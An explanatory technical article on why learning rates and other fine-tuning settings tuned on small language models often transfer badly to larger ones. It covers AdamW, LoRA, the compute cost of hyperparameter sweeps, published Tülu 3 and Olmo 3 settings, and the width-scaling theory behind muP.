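# Why fine-tuning settings that work for small language models often fail on much larger ones

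## The terms needed: fine-tuning, learning rates, adapters and model size

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first pretrain the model on a vast body of general text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller body of material, so that it follows instructions or does a particular job well. Training sets the weights, but developers must choose a much smaller set of numbers, called hyperparameters, before training starts. These include how far the weights move at each step and how many examples each step uses. Developers usually find good values with a sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in the settings under test.

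A hyperparameter sweep is cheap on a small model but can exceed the developer's budget on a very large one. This makes hyperparameter transfer appealing, which means finding a setting on a cheap run and reusing it on an expensive one, either unchanged or rescaled by a rule. Transfer sometimes works, but often the large model trains badly at a value that suited the small one. Explaining why requires some terms.

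### How developers adapt a pretrained model

Openly documented recipes tend to have three training stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on its own answers. A program checks each answer, for instance against the known solution of a maths problem, and rewards only those that pass. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR and ran the stages in this order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used the same sequence for the Allen Institute for AI's reasoning models.

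Developers use very different learning rates at different training stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists learning rates of $3\times10^{-5}$ for SFT, $2.5\times10^{-6}$ for DPO and $5\times10^{-7}$ for RLVR for one OLMo 2 model with a billion weights, a sixtyfold range. For a model with seven billion weights, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives $2.5\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for DPO. The rates differ far more between stages than between these two models, despite the sevenfold gap in size. Developers chose these values, which are not measured optima, but they suggest that no single learning rate is right for a model at every stage.

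### Size, loss and the training step

"Model size" usually means the number of weights, which combines dimensions that matter separately. A transformer, the common design for language models, is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Its depth is the number of blocks. Its width, $n$, which many papers call the hidden size, is the length of the vector that passes from one block to the next. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 has 32 blocks and a width of 4096, and the 32-billion-weight version has 64 blocks and a width of 5120. The larger model has more than four times the weights and twice the depth, but is only a quarter wider.

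*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) points out that the 14- and 32-billion-weight models in the Qwen3 family both have a width of 5120. A 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model that activates only a few of its feed-forward parts for each token is no wider than the 1.7-billion-weight one. A rule that depends on width alone therefore predicts no change between some models of very different sizes.

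The loss measures how badly a model predicts the tokens in its examples. For $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. In SFT the sum often covers only the tokens of the answer. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats on it, which is about the typical level for language-model datasets according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company. A fall of 0.01 nats raises the probability of the right token by about one per cent on (geometric) average. Many of the differences that researchers report in fine-tuning studies are no larger than that.

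Each training step computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples, which is the rate at which the loss would change as each weight changes. The optimiser is the rule that uses the gradient to adjust the weights to lower the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move. The batch size is the number of examples, or of tokens, in one step. O'Neill and colleagues used batches of 8 to 64 examples, while the SFT runs in *Olmo Hybrid* used batches of a million tokens. Batch size also determines how many steps one pass over a dataset takes. For 5,000 examples, a pass takes 625 steps at batch size 8 and about 78 at batch size 64.

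Most runs also vary the learning rate on a schedule. In the one-billion-weight OLMo 2 run, it rose from zero over the first 3% of SFT (a warm-up) and then fell in a straight line back to zero; in RLVR it stayed constant. A cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. Papers normally quote the peak learning rate, so two runs "at $10^{-4}$" can differ a good deal. For example, cosine decay to zero averages only half the peak rate.

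### What AdamW does to the size of a step

In plain gradient descent a weight moves by $\eta$ times its gradient $g$, so a weight with a gradient a hundred times larger moves a hundred times further. Language-model developers mostly use AdamW, which behaves differently. For each weight $\theta$ it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient,

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

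and then takes the step

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\,u_t, \qquad \text{where } u_t = \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The term with $\lambda$, called weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The older Adam optimiser included this pull in the gradient and rescaled it with the rest. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, applied it separately. In their tests on image classifiers, the best weight decay then depended much less on the learning rate.

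The fraction $u_t$ determines how far a weight moves at a given learning rate $\eta$. At the first step, $\hat m$ equals $g$ and $\hat v$ equals $g^2$, so the fraction is $g/|g|$, which is plus or minus one, and the weight moves by $\eta$ whether its gradient was 0.001 or 100. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, showed that the overall scale of the gradients doesn't affect later steps either, because multiplying all the gradients by a constant $c$ multiplies both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by $c$, and the two cancel. A step is smaller than $\eta$ when recent gradients have different signs, because they cancel in $\hat m$ but not in $\hat v$. When a gradient appears after a long run of zeros, the step can be larger than $\eta$, by a factor of about three at Kingma and Ba's default settings. Theorists often drop the averages. For example, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling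 across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, model each step as exactly $\eta$, up or down.

Under AdamW, the learning rate is roughly the distance each weight moves per step. At $\eta = 10^{-5}$, that is about 0.00001 in both small and large models. But these small changes can affect the output more in a wider model, because each layer adds up more of them.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

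In full fine-tuning all the weights may change, and AdamW has to store its two running averages for each of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each pretrained weight matrix $W$ that they wanted to adapt and trained a small added product in its place:

$$W' = W + sBA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ each hold $4096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ weights, so the adapter has 131,072 weights to train, or 0.78% of the number in the frozen matrix. At a fixed rank, the adapter grows in proportion to the model's width while the matrix grows with the square of the width, so the adapter's share shrinks as models get wider. With rank-64 adapters,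 O'Neill and colleagues trained 12.6% of the parameters of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 3.1% of the 32-billion-parameter one.

Hu and colleagues gave $A$ random starting values and set $B$ to zero, so the product $BA$ starts at zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. The multiplier is usually $s = \alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer picks. For example, $\alpha = 32$ at rank 16 gives $s = 2$. Chen and colleagues instead use $\alpha$ for the whole multiplier $s$.

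The learning rate has a different effect in LoRA than in full fine-tuning, even though AdamW uses it in the same way. In LoRA, $\eta$ sets how far the entries of $A$ and $B$ move, and the resulting change in $W'$ also depends on $s$, the rank and the current values of $A$ and $B$. The best learning rates therefore differ, and O'Neill and colleagues found them near $10^{-3}$ for LoRA and near $3\times10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning.

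### The loss curve and regret

Plotting the final loss of each run in a learning-rate sweep against its learning rate, on a logarithmic axis, usually gives a U-shaped curve. On the far left the weights have hardly moved, so the loss is close to that of the pretrained model. As the learning rate increases, the loss falls to a minimum and then rises again. (In reinforcement learning the plot normally shows reward, so the U is upside down.) One side of the U can be steeper than the other. In one of the LoRA set-ups that Chen and colleagues tested, with random $A$ and $s = 1/r$ on a Llama model of about a billion weights, rates only slightly above the best one made training diverge, so the right side rises steeply. The unstable edge is the learning rate at which that steep rise begins.

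Regret is the height of a point above the bottom of this curve. For a chosen learning rate $\eta$,

$$\text{regret}(\eta) = L(\eta) - \min_{\eta'} L(\eta'),$$

where $L(\eta)$ is the final loss at $\eta$ and $\eta'$ runs over all the rates in the sweep. If the best run ends at 0.412 nats and the run with the borrowed setting ends at 0.418, the regret is 0.006 nats. O'Neill and colleagues call the set of rates within 0.01 nats of the optimum the "basin". The width of the basin matters as much as the position of the minimum. When it is wide, the best rate can shift by a factor of two or three between models and the old value still costs next to nothing. "The optimum moved" and "the old setting is now bad" are separate claims, and evidence for the first does not establish the second.

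Regret compares a run only with the others in the same sweep, so it is understated when the grid is coarse or the best value is at the end of the grid. Researchers disagree about which loss to use. O'Neill and colleagues select the rate with the lowest loss on held-out examples, whereas Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, select the one with the lowest training loss. Developers ultimately care about the quality of the answers, and O'Neill and colleagues' data on this are fairly reassuring. With the model, dataset and tuning method held fixed, runs with lower held-out loss tended to score better with task-specific judges, with average rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88, but the link was weak across model families.

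### Three ways for a run to fail

The easiest failure to notice is divergence, in which the steps overshoot, the loss climbs instead of falling, and the run can end with a worse model than it started from. O'Neill and colleagues ran a LoRA sweep across nine models, four datasets and four batch sizes, with 144 runs at the highest learning rate, 0.003. Of these, 38 failed to beat the untouched pretrained model, including all sixteen on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest Llama in the study. Every run at a lower rate beat it. When the same group held the rate constant at 0.003 on an 8-billion-weight Qwen3, the runs finished with losses 1.7 to 5.0 nats above those of their best checkpoints.

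A stable run can also end worse than it could have, because its steps are small enough to make progress but too large to settle near the minimum. On that Qwen3 model at a rate of 0.001, a cosine schedule beat a constant one in all six comparisons, by 0.045 nats on average. The constant runs didn't crash, but they never took the small late steps that the cosine schedule provides.

A learning rate can also be too low, so that the data run out before the weights have changed enough. At a rate of 0.0001, the comparison between the schedules reversed, and the constant rate did better than cosine decay all six times, by 0.0175 nats on average. This is probably because the weights were already changing too little in these runs, and cosine decay cut that change by about half.

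Divergence is easy to spot, but slow learning and failure to settle are not, because a developer who can afford only one run sees a smooth curve and a plausible final number in both cases. A run that learns too slowly needs a higher learning rate, while one that cannot settle needs a learning rate that is lower or decays during training.

### When the curve moves

Reusing a learning rate unchanged assumes that the learning-rate curves of the small and large models roughly line up. Suppose that a small model does best at $3\times10^{-4}$ and diverges at $2\times10^{-3}$ and above, and that a larger model's whole curve sits at learning rates ten times lower. The larger model then does best at $3\times10^{-5}$ and diverges at $2\times10^{-4}$ and above, so reusing $3\times10^{-4}$ would ruin the run. If the larger model's curve sat at rates ten times higher instead, reusing $3\times10^{-4}$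 would only make learning slow.

The best learning rate (the minimum) and the rate above which training becomes unstable (the edge) need not move together. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best LoRA learning rate stayed at about 0.001 from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, but the instability at 0.003 occurred mostly in the larger models, so the safety margin above the best rate apparently did not carry over. Their sweep locates the minimum and the edge only roughly, because neighbouring rates differed by a factor of about three. A difference between the small run and the large one, whether in width, adapter, number of trained blocks, numerical precision, pretrained checkpoint or training method, matters if it shifts the minimum or the edge by a large amount relative to the range of rates that work well (the basin).

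## What a search for good settings costs on a large model

Finding the best learning rate takes several complete training runs, and the developer throws most of the resulting models away. The Tülu 3 models show how much computing a run takes at different sizes. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made them by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion weights (8B, 70B and 405B). According to Lambert and colleagues, the final SFT run took 6 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs) for the 8B model and 50 hours on 64 of them for the 70B model, or 192 GPU-hours against 3,200. The 70B model has about nine times the weights of the 8B model, but its run took nearly seventeen times as many GPU-hours.

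### One modest grid at two sizes

Suppose a developer tries five learning rates and three batch sizes, and runs each combination with two random seeds, which vary chance elements such as the order of the examples. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 runs. The table applies this grid to the hours Lambert and colleagues report for each stage.

| Stage | 8B, one run (GPU-hours) | 70B, one run | 8B, 30 runs | 70B, 30 runs |
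|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 192 | 3,200 | 5,760 | 96,000 |
| DPO | 80 | 1,216 | 2,400 | 36,480 |
| RLVR | 520 | 2,880 | 15,600 | 86,400 |
| All three | 792 | 7,296 | 23,760 | 218,880 |

Ettinger and colleagues price an H100 at $2 an hour, so the SFT grid costs about $11,500 for the 8B model and $192,000 for the 70B model. A developer with only enough hardware for one run at a time would need a week to finish the grid at 8B and two months at 70B.

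These hours come from real runs that differed in more than model size. For example, Ai2 set the 70B RLVR run to use four times as many sampled answers as the 8B run, and the 70B model also saw more preference data. Still, the hours show why reusing settings is tempting. A developer who runs the SFT grid at 8B and then trains the 70B model once with the winning settings uses 5,760 + 3,200 = 8,960 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what searching at 70B would take.

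Two seeds per setting may even be too few. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with different seeds, five 8B models had average benchmark scores between 59.8 and 60.1, but three 70B models scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. At 70B, a gap of a point or two between two learning rates could easily be due to the seeds.

Most developers could not afford the same grid at 405B. The final RLVR run took 46 hours on 256 GPUs, or 11,776 GPU-hours, so 30 such runs would cost about $700,000. Each step took roughly 550 seconds to generate answers, 25 seconds to copy weights between machines and 1,500 seconds to train. One step therefore used about 148 GPU-hours, three-quarters as many as the entire 8B SFT run.

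### Why each stage needs its own search

Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced and has its own loss and typical learning rate. The later stages also add settings that SFT lacks. The most important one in DPO is $\beta$, which controls the trade-off between fitting the preference pairs and staying close to the starting model.

If each of three training stages has 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size, tuning the stages one after another means testing 45 settings. But the best SFT settings may depend on the later stages, and a search that allowed for this would have to cover 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 combinations. Developers therefore usually fix the settings for one stage before they tune the next. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, where they tuned DPO on five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights.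 They used the same SFT learning rate for every model and left a joint search to future work.

Skipping the search at a later stage can lose more performance than the stage adds. On the 4-billion-weight model, Mahadik and colleagues found a gap of about 295 Elo points between the best and worst combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. (Elo is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons.) DPO improved on the SFT model by only 176 points, and the worst combinations left the model below where it started. Lambert and colleagues similarly tried eleven combinations of preference-tuning algorithm and settings on an early Tülu 3 model. Eight scored below the SFT model, one tied with it and two beat it.

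Evaluation adds to the compute a search needs, and using a small model doesn't reduce this part much. The table shows the GPU-hours that Mahadik and colleagues report, divided by the number of settings they tested.

| Qwen3 model | Settings tested | Training per setting (GPU-hours) | Evaluation per setting (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | 23 | 41 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 32 | 36 |
| 4B | 18 | 99 | 40 |
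| 8B | 15 | 105 | 33 |
| 14B | 17 | 165 | 36 |

For DPO, a search on a tiny model saves less than the model's size suggests. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of weights rises 23-fold, while training cost rises about sevenfold and total cost only threefold. Training cost probably rises so slowly because a very small model can't make full use of eight H100s. The group evaluated more thoroughly than most developers would, with eleven benchmarks, two judge models and several checkpoints per run. But they couldn't have relied on validation loss instead, because picking the setting with the lowest loss gave up, on average, about half of the difference in benchmark performance between the best setting and the worst.

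Developers can save more by stopping weak runs early. About 30% of the way through training, the ranking of the settings already resembled the final one, with rank correlations of 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. The early ranking was least reliable for the largest model, at 14B, where stopping early would save the most.

### Searches shrink as models grow

Because of these costs, developers tend to test fewer settings on larger models. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), for example, the researchers tried 48 combinations of learning rate, batch size and $\beta$ for DPO on GPT-2, 32 on the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia and four on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Each DPO run on Llama 2 took about 49 GPU-hours, so the four runs took about 200 GPU-hours, and 48 would have taken about 2,350. The Llama 2 search used a single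 value of $\beta$ and only two learning rates, $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, so it could not have found the best rate if that was near $3\times10^{-7}$.

Ai2 had far more hardware for Olmo 3 and still tested few settings. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied it to the 32-billion-weight model and searched again for good learning rates. For SFT they tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which took 36,864 GPU-hours in total and cost about 74,000 dollars. They also swept the learning rate for DPO, in jobs that each used 64 GPUs for about 18 hours. They say they have to run experiments because the theory of fine-tuning, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is too undeveloped to predict good settings for a given base model.

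Searching for good settings is least practical in reinforcement learning, because a single run can last weeks. After the first release, the Olmo 3 team continued their best 32B run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Comparing two learning rates over that length would have taken twice as many GPU-hours.

For the largest Tülu 3 model, Ai2 mostly did without a search. In Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), the developers explain that computing costs limited their tuning at 405B, and that they followed the principle of "lower learning rates for larger models", in line with earlier practice for Llama models. These are the settings that Lambert and colleagues list for the three sizes:

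| Setting | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT learning rate | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| SFT batch size | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| DPO learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ |
| DPO batch size | 32 | 128 | 256 |
| RLVR learning rate | $3\times10^{-7}$ | $1\times10^{-7}$ | $1\times10^{-7}$ |
| RLVR batch size | 224 | 640 | 1,856 |

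Ai2 lowered the learning rates by a factor of 2.5 or 3 from 8B to 70B, then kept the 70B rates for the 405B model and raised the batch sizes. A larger batch also makes training gentler because it means fewer steps. In DPO, the 8B model took about 8,500 steps and the 70B model about 2,600. The learning rate times the number of steps roughly limits how far AdamW can move a weight. That product fell about eightfold between the two models, although the learning rate fell only 2.5-fold.

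### Conventions and measured optima

The values in the table have very different support, so the table doesn't clearly show that larger models need lower learning rates. Lambert and colleagues chose the SFT rates for 8B and 70B after a hyperparameter search, but a sweep they show in support of $5\times10^{-6}$ used the older Llama 3.0 and an older dataset.

For DPO at 8B, they settled on a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ with one pass over the data, which scored 57.3 in their early tests. With three passes and the same $\beta$, that rate scored 53.4 and $10^{-7}$ scored 56.1. They list no one-pass result for $10^{-7}$, so these tests don't show which rate is best for a single pass.

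Tülu 3 lowered the DPO learning rate for its 70B model on the grounds that this "is common" with larger models, and also reports a small test. On one mix of preference data, the 8B model's rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ scored 72.7, while three lower rates all scored about 71. On the final mix, $2\times10^{-7}$ beat $5\times10^{-7}$ by 74.4 to 71.1. The second result supports the lower rate, but the first supports keeping the 8B rate. Both gaps are also close to the 2.6-point spread between seeds in SFT at 70B.

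The 70B learning rate for RLVR may have been too low. The KL divergence, which measures how far a model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, stayed very low throughout the run, and Lambert and colleagues suspect the lower learning rate was the cause. The average benchmark score rose by only 0.1 points, from 75.9 to 76.0, compared with 0.4 points at 8B. This is weak evidence, since the 70B model already had little room to improve on one of the target benchmarks.

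Published rates also vary a great deal among models of nearly the same size. *OLMo* (2024) describes the fine-tuning of Ai2's first 7-billion-weight model, whose developers chose the SFT rate in "small pilot experiments" and took the DPO settings from an earlier project. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detecting training data, lists settings for its own fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3.

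| Model | Source | SFT learning rate | DPO learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First OLMo, 7B | *OLMo* | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Lambert and colleagues | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Olmo Hybrid, 7B | *Olmo Hybrid* | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Olmo 3, 7B | *WildTrace* | $8\times10^{-5}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ |

The SFT rates span a factor of 40, far more than the factor of 2.5 between Tülu 3's 8B and 70B models. The datasets and batch sizes also differ, so differences between the pretrained models can't explain the whole range, but they do seem to matter. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates than the Tülu 3 recipe had used for Llama 3.1. Ai2 also chose the settings for its 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model independently of those for the 7- and 13-billion-weight ones.

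A list of final settings like this one leaves out the scores at neighbouring learning rates, so readers can't tell how wide the range of good rates was or whether a higher rate would have done better. A single rate would not even describe the final SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3's reasoning model, because Ettinger and colleagues made it by averaging the weights of two models they had trained at different learning rates.

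The rule of using lower learning rates for larger models may still be sensible. A developer who can do only one run has good reason to choose a low rate, because divergence is worse than slow learning. But if developers reason this way, published learning rates will fall with model size whether or not the best rates do. Ai2 itself departed from the rule when it pretrained Olmo 3, giving the 32B model twice the peak learning rate and twice the batch size of the 7B model. To find out how the best rate changes with size, researchers have to run the same sweep at every size, as O'Neill and colleagues did in their 1,008-run study of SFT.

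## Why the same learning rate changes a wider model more

One good theoretical reason to expect the best learning rate to fall as models grow is that their layers get wider. AdamW changes each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ per step regardless of model size, but in a wider layer more of these changes add up in each output.

### From one weight to one output

Consider a layer that multiplies an input vector $x$, with $n$ entries, by a weight matrix $W$. Each output is a sum of $n$ terms, and so is the change in that output after a training step:

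$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \Delta y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta W_{ij}\,x_j.$$

Each $\Delta W_{ij}$ is about $+\eta$ or $-\eta$, so the total depends on whether the terms reinforce each other or cancel.

Suppose the batch holds a single token. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ is then $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with $y_i$. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of this gradient, so $\Delta W_{ij} = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(x_j)$. Multiplying by $x_j$ turns $\mathrm{sign}(x_j)\,x_j$ into $|x_j|$, which is never negative. All $n$ terms therefore push the same way:

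$$\Delta y_i = -\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\;\eta\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j| = -\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\;\eta\,n\,\overline{|x|}.$$

Here $\overline{|x|}$ is the average size of an input entry. Transformers normalise the vectors that enter their layers, which keeps this average roughly the same at every width. The change in the output is therefore proportional to $\eta n$, and keeping it constant as width grows requires $\eta \propto 1/n$.

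If the signs of the weight changes are unrelated to $x$, the terms mostly cancel. The variances of independent terms add, so the sum's variance is proportional to $\eta^2 n$ and its typical size to $\eta\sqrt n$. To keep the effect constant as width grows, $\eta$ then only needs to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The table shows both cases for input entries of size one, starting from a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ at width 1,024.

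| | Width 1,024 | Width 8,192 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output change at $\eta = 10^{-5}$, aligned | 0.0102 | 0.0819 | 8 |
| Output change at $\eta = 10^{-5}$, random | 0.00032 | 0.00091 | 2.8 |
| $\eta$ that keeps the aligned change constant | $10^{-5}$ | $1.25\times10^{-6}$ | 1/8 |
| $\eta$ that keeps the random change constant | $10^{-5}$ | $3.5\times10^{-6}$ | 1/2.8 |

Real updates fall somewhere between the two cases, and a slight alignment can be hard to detect in a narrow model. Suppose 51% of the weight changes match the sign of their input and 49% oppose it. The surplus contributes $0.02\,\eta n$. At width 1,024 that is about $20\eta$, less than the $32\eta$ from the random part, but at width 8,192 it is about $164\eta$, more than the random part's $91\eta$. A developer who measured only narrow models would see growth close to $\sqrt n$ and underestimate the change in a wide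 one.

Before pretraining, the weights are random. Developers usually draw them with variance $1/n$, so a typical weight is about 0.031 at width 1,024 and 0.011 at width 8,192, and the outputs start at the same size in both models. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* that the starting weights are independent of the data, so for a given weight size the first outputs scale with $\sqrt n$. The first update depends on the data, so from then on the weights can align with it and the scaling can be anything up to $n$. For the inner layers under Adam, the researchers derive a largest stable learning rate proportional to $1/n$ with full alignment and to $1/\sqrt n$ with none.

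The embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, doesn't sum over the width. It looks up a row of a table, so changing an entry by $\eta$ changes the output by $\eta$ at any width. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) point out in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* that the embedding layer's learning rate therefore should not fall with width, while the inner layers' rates should. The usual practice of using one learning rate for the whole model can't satisfy both requirements.

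### muP and transfer without a second search

Maximal update parametrization, or muP, applies this reasoning to training a model from scratch. It aims to make each step change every layer's outputs by about the same amount at every width. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) worked out the rules for Adam and proposed zero-shot transfer, in which a developer tunes a small proxy model and copies the settings to a large one without further tuning.

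| Part of the model | Starting variance, usual | Starting variance, muP | Adam rate, usual | Adam rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | constant | constant | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Inner matrices | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $\eta$ | $\eta/n$ |
| Output matrix | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ | $\eta$ | $\eta/n$ |

Developers fix a base width $n_0$ and use the rate $\eta\,n_0/n$, which equals $\eta$ in the small model. muP also changes how attention scores are scaled. Each score is the dot product of two vectors with $d$ entries. The usual design divides it by $\sqrt d$, which assumes the vectors are unrelated, whereas muP divides by $d$ because training makes them line up. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) later gave an elementary derivation based on how far a matrix can stretch a vector. An $n$ by $n$ matrix of entries $\pm\eta$ whose signs form a fully aligned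 pattern can stretch a vector by a factor of $\eta n$, so keeping that stretch constant as $n$ grows again requires $\eta$ to scale as $1/n$.

In *Tensor Programs V*, the best learning rate for small transformers differed clearly across widths from 128 to 8,192 under the usual set-up, but stayed nearly the same under muP. On a translation task, settings copied from a model a quarter as wide made training diverge under the usual set-up. Under muP, copied settings gave a median translation score of 35.33, compared with 35.00 for tuning the target model directly with the same total computing budget.

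The main experiment used the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, which has 32 blocks and a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues cut the width to 256 to get a proxy with about 40 million weights, then ran a random search for training settings on it. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. With the settings from the search, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published 13-billion-weight GPT-3.

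A difference in numerical precision makes that comparison less clear. The muP model diverged often enough that the researchers trained it with 32-bit numbers, but the rerun baseline used 16-bit numbers, and they lacked the resources to repeat it at the higher precision. They also didn't sweep the learning rate at 6.7 billion weights, so the experiment shows that the copied settings were good but not that they were the best.

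They also stated that settings used mainly for regularisation, or preventing overfitting, do not transfer. Examples are dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay. The right amount of regularisation depends on the size of the dataset as well as the model, so they wrote that muP is "generally not applicable to the finetuning of pretrained models", where the dataset is usually small. In their tests, transfer was reliable only above certain minimums, including about 5,000 training steps, and many fine-tuning runs are shorter than that.

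### What changes when the model is already trained

Besides regularisation, another obstacle is that a released checkpoint has a fixed width, as Chen and colleagues point out in their work on block count. A developer who wants to fine-tune a model of width 4,096 cannot make a 256-wide copy to tune on, because cutting the matrices down would discard most of what the model learned in pretraining. The nearest substitute is a smaller checkpoint from the same family, which was trained separately.

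The muP rules also set the starting weights and learning rates together, but a developer who downloads a checkpoint cannot choose the starting weights. Chen and colleagues explain that the published rules assume random starting values, while a checkpoint's values come from a pretraining run that outsiders cannot observe. LoRA is a partial exception because its added matrices start from known values, which allowed Chen and colleagues to derive width rules for it.

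Part of the derivation still applies to a trained model. The formula for $\Delta y_i$ contains the inputs and the weight changes but not the weights, so a first step at $\eta = 10^{-5}$ should still change the outputs of a wider checkpoint more if its inputs have a similar scale. With random starting weights, theory also gives the size of the existing outputs, and therefore how large the change is relative to them. But in a trained model, both that size and how much change the rest of the network can tolerate (which depends on sharpness) depend on the particular checkpoint.

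Models in one family can differ in the size of their weights because their developers trained them differently. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* that under AdamW, the growth of the weights from updates and their shrinkage from weight decay eventually balance. A typical weight then has a size proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the pretraining learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Ai2 gave the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 twice the peak pretraining learning rate of the 7-billion-weight version. If both had the same weight decay and enough time to balance, the larger model's weights would be about 1.4 times larger, and a given fine-tuning step would change them by a smaller fraction. This would raise the larger model's best fine-tuning learning rate, while the width effect lowers it.

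The length of pretraining can matter too. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares small models pretrained with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser. Up to a certain amount of pretraining data, the Muon models fine-tuned at least as well as the AdamW models. Beyond that amount, they fine-tuned worse.

Models in the same released family also tend to differ only modestly in width. The larger Olmo 3 is a quarter wider than the smaller one, so even the full $1/n$ rule lowers the learning rate by only a fifth. The 14- and 32-billion-weight Qwen3 models are equally wide. If a learning rate works well on one model in either pair but ruins training on the other, width is unlikely to be the reason.

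### Alignment fades during pretraining

The $1/n$ rule rests on updates staying aligned with the inputs. Kosson and colleagues measured whether they do, while pretraining Llama-style models of up to a billion weights. They split the relative change in a layer's outputs $Y$ into two factors:

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = \frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}.$$

The bars denote the overall size of a matrix (the root of its summed squares). $\alpha_{\Delta W}$ measures how well the update lines up with the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha_W$ does the same for the existing weights. The theory behind muP assumes that updates align fully with the inputs and that weights align only randomly, so the ratio $\alpha_{\Delta W}/\alpha_W$ grows as $\sqrt n$. A layer eight times wider then needs relative weight changes 2.8 times smaller. Its starting weights are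 also 2.8 times smaller, and the two factors multiply to give the eightfold cut in the learning rate.

The assumption held only briefly. Early in training, the ratio fell to about one and stayed there at every width tested. After that, equal relative changes in the weights produce equal relative changes in the outputs, so a wider model no longer needs smaller relative steps.

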